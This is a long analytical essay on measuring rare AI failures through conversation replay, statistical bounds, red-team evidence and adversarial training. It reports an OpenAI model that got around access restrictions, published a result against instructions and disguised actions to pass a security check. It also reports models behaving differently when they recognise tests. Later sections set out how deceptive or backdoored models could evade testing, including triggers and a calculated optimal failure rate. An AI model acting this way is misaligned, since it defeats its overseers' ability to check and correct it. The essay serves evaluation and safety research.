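The one success so far came when an automated audit by Williams and colleagues flagged calculator hacking in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, which means OpenAI could have caught the behaviour before the real release. Williams and colleagues consider this limited evidence because it rests on a single, fairly common behaviour. They also already knew the release's problems when they ran the audit.

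An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations after release found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, the researchers can be fairly confident that they missed none more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies, though rarer kinds could still exist. They did not measure the audit's actual detection rate.

### Tests that look like tests

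OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained two models to reason about a written policy against scheming before they acted. The share of tests in which OpenAI's o3 took covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI acknowledges that part of this improvement may come from the model getting better at recognising tests, in which case that part would disappear in real use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), also from Apollo and OpenAI, reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

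Williams and colleagues measured how much of this awareness a replay removes. They showed conversations from several sources to GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how somebody will oversee or check its work.

| | Real use | Replayed conversations | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
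|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Reward-hacking tests check whether a model cheats to get a better score, for example on coding tasks that nobody can solve honestly. Ordinary coding and mathematics tests were just as recognisable, at 99% to 100%. In its explanations, the model mostly cited obvious cues such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

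Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. On a scale from 0 to 100, a monitoring model rated the average influence of metagaming on the model's decisions at about 50 in the scheming tests and 73 in the reward-hacking tests, compared with 0.08 in real use. These ratings are one language model's judgement of another's reasoning, so the exact numbers mean little, but the gap is very large.

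The figures come from fixed sets of test prompts, and a human red team may be harder to recognize as testers. Someone who spends an afternoon trying to talk a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent looks much like a real user with the same aim. The evidence is therefore stronger against fixed test prompts than against human testers.

The replayed conversations produced slightly less awareness than real ones. A commenter on the forum version of Williams and colleagues' announcement suggested that models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and that the simpler replays contain fewer such events.

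Other people are trying to make written tests harder to recognise. Ivanov reports that he has built scheming tests that models could not distinguish from real use, though he is describing his own method. He also argues that it is acceptable for a model to always suspect a test, because it then behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. Neither approach would help with a model that waits for a sign found only in real deployment.

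### Auditing without private conversations

Only the company that runs a chat service has its users' conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's study. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with people who got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. The researchers had five recent OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

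The old chats predicted failures better than one might expect. Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 for WildChat and 1.75 for OpenAI's recent conversations. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat messages at a rate similar to that in real use, although the users who wrote those messages had never encountered the model.

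It was much less useful for multi-step work with tools. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to such work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. The sampled conversations also had little content. About two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Auditors can use the same chats to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models.

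This result gives some support to the view that adversarial tests indicate ordinary reliability, because a method designed to provoke failures ranked the models in almost the same order as a sample of everyday chats did. Sheahan and Carroll offer another explanation, that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common failures, such as making things up, and provide little information about the rare, serious ones it was built to find. They don't know which explanation is right, and under either one, a ranking does not show how often the best model fails. The judge was also an OpenAI model and may have scored other OpenAI models too generously, though an older OpenAI judge produced almost the same order.

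A hospital with an existing helpline could, with its patients' consent, put their past questions to each model it is considering and have pharmacists grade a sample of the answers. This would measure failures on the hospital's own traffic, in the languages its patients speak, without needing WildChat or OpenAI's data.

### What old conversations leave out

Users change their behaviour when a new model comes out. OpenAI lists new tools, product changes, world events and seasons as reasons last month's conversations may not resemble next month's. For the GPT-5 models the problem was modest, and the researchers think that using only the most recent conversations would reduce it further. They also warn that their results do not show what would happen after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

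Attackers are a harder case, because they adapt on purpose. The logs contain tricks that people tried on the old model. Suppose 1 message in 100,000 comes from someone who wants malware, and the old tricks work on the new model 1% of the time. The replay then gives a forecast of 1 failure in 10 million messages. A month after release, somebody posts a new trick that works 90% of the time, and the failure rate rises ninetyfold even if the number of attackers stays the same. If the post attracts ten times as many attackers, the rate is 900 times the forecast. The replay could not have predicted this, because nobody had written the trick yet.

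The GPT-5.4 results fit this worry but do not confirm it. For the 11 kinds of disallowed content, the forecast was too low in eight cases, too high in two and right in one. Adapting attackers would cause this pattern, but so would a flaw in the replay, which Williams and colleagues blame for most of their large errors. They also measured the real rates one to three weeks after release, which left attackers little time to learn. Nobody has published a test of how well such forecasts hold up against people deliberately looking for new weaknesses. To find such weaknesses, a developer still needs a red team, and OpenAI describes the simulation as an addition to red-teaming, not a replacement.

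Models that use tools are hard to replay for a different reason. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself, may edit files, search the web and run programs hundreds of times in one session. The developer can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems, because it could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer service agents. Its engineers run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and replace any tool that would change a customer's records with a stand-in that returns plausible answers. This caught agents that called tools incorrectly, but it didn't test the real banking systems behind the tools.

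Williams and colleagues went further, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They had a second language model simulate the tools and gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra material and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

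Even a convincing simulation starts from what the old model did, which can be a problem when a new model behaves very differently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some employees access and monitored its use. The model got around restrictions on outside access and published a result that its instructions told it to share only within the company. In another task, it disguised its actions to get past a security check. OpenAI's tests before deployment had caught none of this. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks, and added monitoring that looks at whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

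This is good evidence that real use reveals failures that prepared tests miss. It is weaker evidence for replaying old conversations, because earlier models stopped when they met the same restrictions. A simulated tool can reproduce a barrier the old model ran into, but it probably can't reproduce a weakness the old model never found. In cases like this, releasing a model to a small group and watching closely gives a developer information that replay can't.

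Rare failures would remain hard to measure even with more realistic simulations. OpenAI says its method cannot measure behaviours that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A larger sample would make rarer failures measurable, and the researchers also suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias afterwards. But at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, a failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages would happen 12,500 times a day, and the syrup fault is fifty times rarer.

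## The case that testing cannot establish very low failure rates

A developer who wants to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages could check more messages. How many would it take to show that a model gives the wrong syrup dose no more than once in 10 million?

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the developer draws n messages independently from the deployment distribution, checks every answer and finds no failures. If the model fails on each message with probability p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the developer rejects any value of p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is very close to −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on p is therefore

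p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. A developer who finds no failures in 300 messages can rule out failure rates above 1 in 100. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10 million takes 30 million messages without a failure. A pharmacist who spent one minute on each answer would need about 250 working years to check them all. A single failure in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need 47 million messages to rule out the same rate.

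In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) start with no opinion about a program's failure rate. After the program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of lasting another t₀. After 30 million messages without a failure, a developer would have even odds of a failure in the next 30 million, which a service with 100 million messages a day receives in about seven hours.

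Someone with good reasons to expect a reliable program can start with more confidence in it, but the test then adds little to that confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

### Software for aircraft

Aircraft engineers have faced this problem for decades. The usual requirement for critical systems in civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

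In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to establish very low failure rates by testing. Their example is a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every 10 billion hours.

| Copies under test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
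| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These are the shortest possible tests. A test that stops at the first failure gives a very rough estimate, and a good estimate would take several times as long.

Language models are easier to test than flight-control software. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. A program that gets one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second would take only 1.3 years to test to the same standard. A chat model's users may wait minutes or days between messages, while a developer can run thousands of copies continuously. A company that answers 2.5 billion messages a day could answer 30 million test messages with just over 1% of one day's computing.

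Someone still has to decide whether each answer is correct, as Butler and Finelli point out. A language model could do this instead of the pharmacist. At the false-alarm rate assumed earlier, people would still have to read about 3,000 harmless answers that the model flagged. Missed failures are a bigger problem. If the judge catches only a share s of the failures, the bound on p rises to 3/(s × n), so a judge that misses half of them doubles the number of messages needed for the same bound. Developers can measure s for familiar kinds of failure by giving the judge known examples, but they can't do this for a kind that nobody has seen.

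Testing for failure rates as low as 1 in 10 million is expensive but possible for a large AI company, provided it trusts the judge, but it is not feasible for a hospital.

### Shortcuts that did not work

One way engineers have tried to reach low failure rates with less testing is to combine several imperfect parts. Suppose a model writes a dangerous answer once in 10,000 messages and a separate classifier misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous answer reaches the user once in 10 million messages, and the developer can confirm both rates with a few tens of thousands of tests.

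Butler and Finelli examined the same idea for aircraft software, where several teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard inputs. A model and a classifier trained on similar data may also fail on the same inputs, so a developer who wants to show that this happens less than once in 10 million inputs has to test the combined system 30 million times.

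Another shortcut is to extrapolate from the bugs already fixed. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as its programmers removed six bugs. They fitted a curve to the decline and extended it to the level an aircraft would need. On that curve, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

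A developer's record is not enough either. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company whose last n products all met the requirement. If one starts with no opinion about the company's methods, the probability that the next product also meets it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short.

### What a clean red-team result is worth

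A July 2026 preprint by Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, applies this kind of reasoning to red teams. It contributes a way to work out, before a test begins, what a clean result would prove. Kaur does not claim that the mathematics is new.

Kaur compares two hypotheses. If the risk is elevated, the model fails at a rate p. If it is acceptable, the model fails at half that rate, because safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of getting it under the first hypothesis divided by the chance under the second:

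Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

A ratio near 1 means the result is almost no evidence either way. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds that the risk is elevated. The following figures are for a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| Failure rate if the risk is elevated | Likelihood ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 3.8 bits |
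| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.375 bits |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.038 bits |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 0.004 bits |

Someone who starts with a 50% probability of elevated risk would lower it to 7% in the first row and to 49.9% in the last.

Most of the test sets that Kaur examined are large enough to detect common failures. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of answering 299 prompts without a failure, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many. If the model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts, getting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, but the largest set has 2,100.

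Kaur also calculates the boundary rate, the failure rate below which no feasible number of clean tests can provide a given amount of evidence. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent tests and wants at least one bit of evidence, the boundary is ln 2/(100,000 × 0.5), or about 1 in 72,000. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, and running more tests would lower the boundary. With 1.3 million graded conversations, the number OpenAI used in its simulation study, it would be about 1 in 940,000. For the syrup fault, one bit would take about 14 million clean messages.

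One bit would often not be enough. Kaur derives the standard from how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 100 and about 92 million at 1 in 10 million.

### Red teams that can tell models apart

These numbers are for fixed lists of prompts. A skilled red team can provide far more evidence per trial, where a trial is a whole campaign in which the team starts afresh and adapts its attacks as it goes. Suppose a campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and in 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 1 in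 1,000.

A clean result is evidence only because the two percentages differ. If the team also finds a failure in 85% of acceptable models, a campaign that finds nothing provides only 0.58 bits of evidence. If the team succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, failing to break one is no evidence at all. Published attack success rates therefore do not show how much evidence a clean result provides.

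This supports the view that a model that is hard to break is reliable, as long as somebody has measured both percentages. Kaur made up the ones above for illustration. Measuring the first requires a positive control, a model known to have the problem. A developer could train a copy of its model to have the syrup fault and count how many red teams notice. If nine out of ten do, and the tenth missed it through bad luck, then a new team finding no such fault in the real model is good evidence that the fault isn't there.

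But the developer can only plant faults that somebody has thought of. Ninety per cent success on a planted dosing fault is weak evidence of whether the same teams would find calculator hacking. The acceptable model is also hard to obtain, since the developer would need to know already that it is acceptable. And if the real model behaves better when it recognises a test but the control does not, the campaign will seem more informative than it is.

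Developers can also overstate their evidence by miscounting trials. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, that is one trial. A developer who counts it as a hundred could claim 317 bits of evidence instead of three.

### Failures that nobody reaches

Testers tend to find the common failures early, so each new one is usually harder to find. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano illustrates the problem by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. The tenth then takes 17 minutes and the 25th about a year. A thousand times as much testing would reveal only ten more. If a model were used a million times as much in deployment as in testing, about twenty failures that the testers missed would appear.

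Christiano supposes the doubling, but real software shows a similar pattern. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a military-style command and control system whose programmers fixed each failure as it appeared. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. The program kept improving, but each improvement took proportionally more testing.

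They attribute this to the spread of failure rates among faults, and cite data that E. N. Adams published in 1984 on large IBM systems. About a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Such a fault would almost certainly never cause an error on a single computer, but it would cause about two a year across 10,000 computers running the same software.

### A bound for many faults

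In 1996, Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, worked out how much risk undiscovered faults can leave behind. As in Frankl and colleagues' model of operational testing, a fault that causes failures at a rate λ matters later only if it survives the testing time T. Its expected contribution is its rate times its chance of survival, or

λe^(−λT)

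The derivative with respect to λ is e^(−λT) × (1 − λT), which is zero at λ = 1/T. The contribution is largest there, at 1/(eT). After a million test messages, for example, different faults contribute as follows.

| Rate of the fault | Chance it survives | Expected contribution per message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 1 in 2.2 billion |
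| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 1 in 11 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 1 in 101 million |

Testing finds the common faults, and the very rare ones do little harm individually. The worst are those that appear about once in the whole test. Since no fault can contribute more than 1/(eT), a model with N faults fails at an expected rate of at most

N/(eT)

This bound helps a developer because it holds whatever the rates of the individual faults. If a model has 100 faults and is tested on 30 million messages, with every failure fixed, its expected failure rate is at most about 1 in 815,000. On a service with 100 million messages a day, that could mean more than 120 failures a day. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10 million would take about 370 million test messages.

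The bound is usually pessimistic because it assumes every fault has the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the true failure rate is about a quarter of the bound.

Brady, Anderson and Ball independently reached a similar result in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. They argue that the failure rate of a large program after t tests is close to k/t over a wide range, where k is a constant. This would happen if, for example, there were as many faults with rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and so on. After t tests, the faults that contribute most to the failure rate are those with rates around 1/t. Testing ten times as long removes most of them, but then an equally large group of faults that are ten times rarer contributes most. Christiano's supposition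 gives the same 1/t decline if users run into the Nth failure about once in 2^N seconds.

Adams's data on IBM's mainframe operating systems agree well with this spread over several orders of magnitude. So a developer has to double the testing done so far to halve the failure rate. Going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million takes a thousand times as much testing.

Brady and colleagues observe that a debugging team usually improves a program quickly and then reaches diminishing returns. When another tester takes over, several important bugs often turn up soon afterwards. The first team's discovery rate fell because it had exhausted the parts of the program it was testing, and a red team that has stopped finding failures may have done the same.

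Adams's data also count against the most pessimistic reading of the long tail. Most of the benefit of fixing faults in advance came from a relatively small number of common ones, which appear early. For a typical user, he preferred to fix the rest only after they caused trouble. That was sensible advice for mainframes, where a rare fault usually wasted a few hours of someone's time, but it is much less sensible for a failure that nobody can undo.

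### Independent trials and a stable mix of inputs

The rule of three assumes independent trials. A random sample of logged messages meets this assumption even if the original messages arrived in batches, but the logs may not include a failure that comes in rare bursts. Test sets written from templates do not meet it. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so a developer would need 102 million prompts instead of 30 million.

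The many-faults bound doesn't require the faults to be independent, because expected contributions add up either way. But it requires each fault to have a stable rate, which depends on a stable mix of inputs. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) describes a small program with two branches. Testers send 99% of the inputs down one branch and 1% down the other, but users' inputs split evenly between them. The bound on the failure rate is then 17 times higher in use than in testing. The earlier model that nobody tested in Swahili has the same problem. The bound returns to its original level only after long use in which every failure is fixed.

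Red-team prompts can differ greatly from real use. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts within the sets had an average similarity of 0.19 to each other and 0.055 to the real messages. Without an assumption linking the two kinds of input, finding no failures on red-team prompts places no limit on failures in real use. Kaur notes that the real messages came from ordinary users, so the test sets may be closer to what attackers send.

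Both calculations also depend on what happens after a failure. The rule of three describes one fixed model, so if the developer retrains it after the 29 millionth message, the count strictly starts again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary programs. A bad repair can do unlimited damage, and they see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time without trouble. Bishop and Bloomfield are more optimistic, arguing that the same kind of bound applies to a fault introduced by a repair, counted from the time of the repair, so its effect fades with further testing. This holds if repairs introduce only a few faults. But retraining adjusts a very large number of the model's internal values at once, and nobody knows how many faults that introduces.

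### Does a neural network have separate faults?

A fault in an ordinary program is usually a wrong line of code, which a programmer can correct without changing anything else. A neural network has no such line to correct, and training it on one failure changes its behaviour on many other inputs, improving some and worsening others. There may therefore be no definite number of faults N to put into the bound.

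Bishop and Bloomfield consider the extreme case of a program with infinitely many infinitely small faults, which may be closer to a neural network. In this case, testing and fixing leave the failure rate unchanged. Suppose that a model fails on 1 in 100,000 messages, and the developer tests it on a million messages and fixes the faults they find. If a single fault causes all the failures, the developer will probably find it within the first few hundred thousand messages and see no more failures after fixing it. If the failures come from a million faults that each affect one message in 100 billion, the developer will find and fix about ten of them, which will barely change the failure rate.

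The developer can tell these cases apart by whether failures become rarer as testing continues. Failures stop in the first case and continue at the same rate in the second. A falling discovery rate on randomly sampled messages is therefore evidence that the model has faults large enough to fix.

Real language models probably lie in between. Calculator hacking resembled a single fault, because it was one recognisable habit that appeared in many conversations. But rewording a harmful request can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, which suggests that some failures are scattered across many small groups of inputs. Without a way to count faults, a developer cannot calculate N/(eT) for a language model. The rule of three still applies, because it concerns only the overall failure rate.

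### How low does the rate need to be?

Some uses can tolerate a failure rate higher than 1 in 10 million. A hospital helpline that receives 1,000 messages a day would see a fault that rare about once in 27 years. If the hospital could tolerate one wrong dose a year, it would need a rate below about 1 in 365,000. Establishing that takes roughly 1.1 million test messages without a wrong dose, which is still too many for its pharmacists to check. If a nurse reviewed every answer about doses and caught 99% of the errors, the hospital would need a rate of only about 1 in 3,650, and 11,000 such messages would be enough. However, the nurse may miss errors on the same questions that are difficult for the model.

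Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing systems so that nobody has to rely on extremely reliable software. Under British nuclear power guidelines at the time, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

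Software sometimes replaces something less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately reliable machine could reduce risk because surgeons make mistakes too. A helpline that gives one wrong dose in 100,000 answers might be safer than leaving a tired parent to guess.

These replies don't help with harms that would be catastrophic even once. Suppose a developer wants the chance of any such failure in a year to be at most 1%. If the model will receive V messages that year, the probability of failure per message can be at most 0.01/V. By the rule of three, the developer needs 3/(0.01/V) = 300 × V clean tests before release, which is 300 years' worth of traffic. For a tolerance of 0.1%, it would be 3,000 years' worth.

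These numbers assume that a tester can only run the model and count failures. Some researchers have proposed estimators that extrapolate to failures too rare to sample, and Kaur acknowledges that a way to elicit failures in fewer than about 1/p trials would move the boundary. For harms below that boundary, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging their test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

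## The case that the adversary must be stronger than anything in deployment

No developer can run 300 years' worth of failure-free tests before a release. For harms that would be catastrophic even once, some researchers would instead build an adversary that can find every such failure first. It would have to be better at triggering failures than any attacker or unlucky coincidence the model will meet after release.

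### High stakes and low stakes

Ziegler and colleagues define a high-stakes setting by a measure of the system's average performance on its ordinary task and a definition of the catastrophic failures it must avoid in deployment. The goal of high-stakes reliability is to do the task well without a single catastrophic failure. Avoiding failure alone would be trivial, since a filter that blocked every sentence would have kept all injuries out of Redwood's stories. The researchers therefore also asked people to compare the filtered stories with unfiltered ones.

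They assume that during training somebody can recognise a catastrophe in any example they examine. Such checks may be too expensive after release, since a company might pay people to look closely at tens of thousands of outputs but not at hundreds of millions. Because current techniques may not prevent every catastrophe, and very low failure rates are hard to measure, they propose two measures of red-team discovery as substitutes: the failure rate on inputs that adversaries wrote to cause a catastrophe, and the difficulty of finding a new one.

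Low-stakes settings don't need an adversary. Paul Christiano, in *low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The developer can then train on the decisions that come up. When the inputs change, the model does badly until the developer retrains it, but the damage in that time is small.

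Christiano also gives a formal version. Suppose an AI system makes T decisions, each of which can lose at most ρ, and retraining takes as long as k decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved model, within a constant times ρk√T. The most that could be lost is ρT, so the loss as a share of that maximum is about k/√T. If k is 100, that share is 10% after a million decisions and 1% after 100 million. The standard proof doesn't cover neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

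If one decision could let a model disable the system that retrains it, ρ is everything at stake and the bound is useless.

### What the adversary has to do

Christiano hopes that in high-stakes settings, if a well-trained adversary can't find an input that causes a catastrophe, none exists. This inference requires a very capable adversary.

The adversary has to reach every kind of input that can occur in deployment. The contractors who attacked Redwood's classifier used only a handful of strategies, and Ziegler said in his podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that there are almost certainly others. Redwood widened the search by letting contractors write the story generator's sentence themselves, even if the generator would never have produced it. Ziegler explained that a generator trying to get something past the classifier could start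 writing sentences that had been unlikely before.

The adversary also has to make the input convincing. To learn whether an agent would steal money if it had access to a bank, a tester needs a simulated bank that the agent can't distinguish from a real one. Current tests are often less convincing than this. For example, when GPT-5.2 was given scheming tests, it labelled nearly all of them as tests.

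Someone must then recognise the failure. Redwood's labellers disagreed about 0.4% of randomly sampled passages and about 10% of adversarial ones. The team also tried to train a language model to write attacks, but the model often produced harmless passages that one of the classifiers had wrongly flagged. The team had no automatic way to tell these false alarms from passages that described real injuries, and a program that could do so reliably would have been a better classifier than the one under attack.

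Finally, the adversary has to find the worst failures as well as borderline ones. Redwood's contractors tended to submit ambiguous injuries, while the researchers used the same tool with different strategies and found more obvious ones.

Developers have some advantages over attackers. They can replay one conversation a thousand times with different endings, read the model's internals, and switch off the other safeguards. But attackers have more people and more time. If users send a million times as many messages after release as the developer tested, the developer's adversary would have to be a million times as efficient to find the same failures first. For comparison, Redwood's tool for suggesting word changes shortened its contractors' searches by about a third.

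### Triggers that nobody can write

Ziegler describes two ways a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal, could get through testing. It could wait for a clear sign that it has been released, or it could fail at random, so rarely that testers would probably miss it.

Christiano's example of the first involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. It is the product of two primes that nobody has published. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains the two primes, which it can check with a single multiplication. An adversary who understands the model's internals perfectly still can't write that input without factoring the number. If somebody publishes the factors, any user can paste them into a message. Until then, the red team's success rate and the probability of failure in deployment are both zero, but in the worst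 case, an input containing the primes, the model always misbehaves.

Evan Hubinger, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, generalises the example to any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. The date is a simpler signal, because deployment comes after the training text ends. A tester can write "it is March 2031" and add invented news. This would expose a model that accepts the date without evidence, but a model could require stronger evidence, such as a long stretch of Bitcoin's public ledger, which takes little computation to check and an enormous amount to fake.

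Not every trigger of this kind supports the argument. Redwood's paper, in a passage Filan quotes, describes a hypothetical model that misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input starts with 80 zero bits. (A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random.) About one input in 10²⁴ qualifies, so at 2.5 billion messages a day the first would arrive by chance after more than a trillion years. With 40 zero bits it would arrive after about 440 days. But an adversary who had found the rule inside the model could then hash a trillion variations of a message on one computer within minutes, without running the model at all. So a well-informed adversary could also find any trigger that ordinary users could hit by chance, at least when checking an input takes this little computation. RSA-2048 is different because somebody else's discovery makes the input available.

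Filan also raised the possibility that a model could steer events towards a situation unlike anything in training and misbehave only there. Ziegler answered that the steering is already unacceptable, so whoever oversees the model has to catch it at that stage. This is reasonable if the individual steps look suspicious, but they may not.

Testing for a trigger also assumes that the model stays the same. Hubinger describes a model that is harmless only because it hasn't thought long enough, or learned enough about its situation, to become deceptive. A ten-minute test is weak evidence of what such a model would do in a month-long task.

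### Backdoors that a trainer plants

Someone who trains a model can also deliberately hide a trigger in it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some of these backdoors are impossible to find with a realistic amount of computing.

Their first construction works on any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which web browsers use to check that a site is genuine. The altered model checks whether its input carries a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If so, it gives the output the key holder wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. If nobody can forge signatures efficiently, an assumption internet security already depends on, then a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs can't efficiently find any input on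 which the two models differ.

Someone who reads the altered model's internals might notice the signature check. The second construction hides the tampering even from such a reader, but for a much simpler kind of model, which learns from randomly generated features. The dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers. If a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe, a tester who has the finished model and all the training data can't efficiently detect the tampering.

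These theorems are about dishonest trainers. They don't show that ordinary training produces such a backdoor, and the second one doesn't cover large language models. But they matter to a hospital that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust. A red team that can only send messages can't rule out the first kind of backdoor, however long it spends, because only the supplier holds the key.

### Failures at random

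The second strategy on Ziegler's list needs no trigger. Hubinger estimates the risk much as Littlewood and Strigini did for ordinary programs, but counts steps instead of running time. A model takes N steps in training and then M steps in deployment, and behaves acceptably on each step with the same unknown probability p. Before training, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After N acceptable steps, the probability density of p is (N + 1)p^N. The chance that the next M steps are all acceptable is the average of p^M over that density:

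∫₀¹ (N + 1) p^(N+M) dp = (N + 1)/(N + M + 1)

The chance of at least one failure in deployment is therefore

M/(N + M + 1)

After a million clean training steps, the estimated chance of at least one failure in a billion deployment steps is 99.9%. ChatGPT would reach a billion messages in under ten hours. To reduce the chance to 1%, the developer needs about 99 clean training steps for every deployment step. Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative, since random misbehaviour may be unlikely to begin with.

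A deceptive model that could choose its own failure rate would choose one low enough to get through training without failing but high enough to produce a failure in deployment. If p is its probability of not failing on any given step, its chance of doing both over N training steps and M deployment steps is p^N × (1 − p^M), which is largest when p^M = N/(N + M). With a million training steps and a billion in deployment, the best rate for the model is about one failure in 145 million steps.

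| Training steps | Deployment steps | Chance of a deployment failure after clean training, all values of p equally plausible | Chance that a model with the best failure rate gets through training and then fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 billion | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 50% | 25% |
| 100 billion | 1 billion | 1% | 0.4% |

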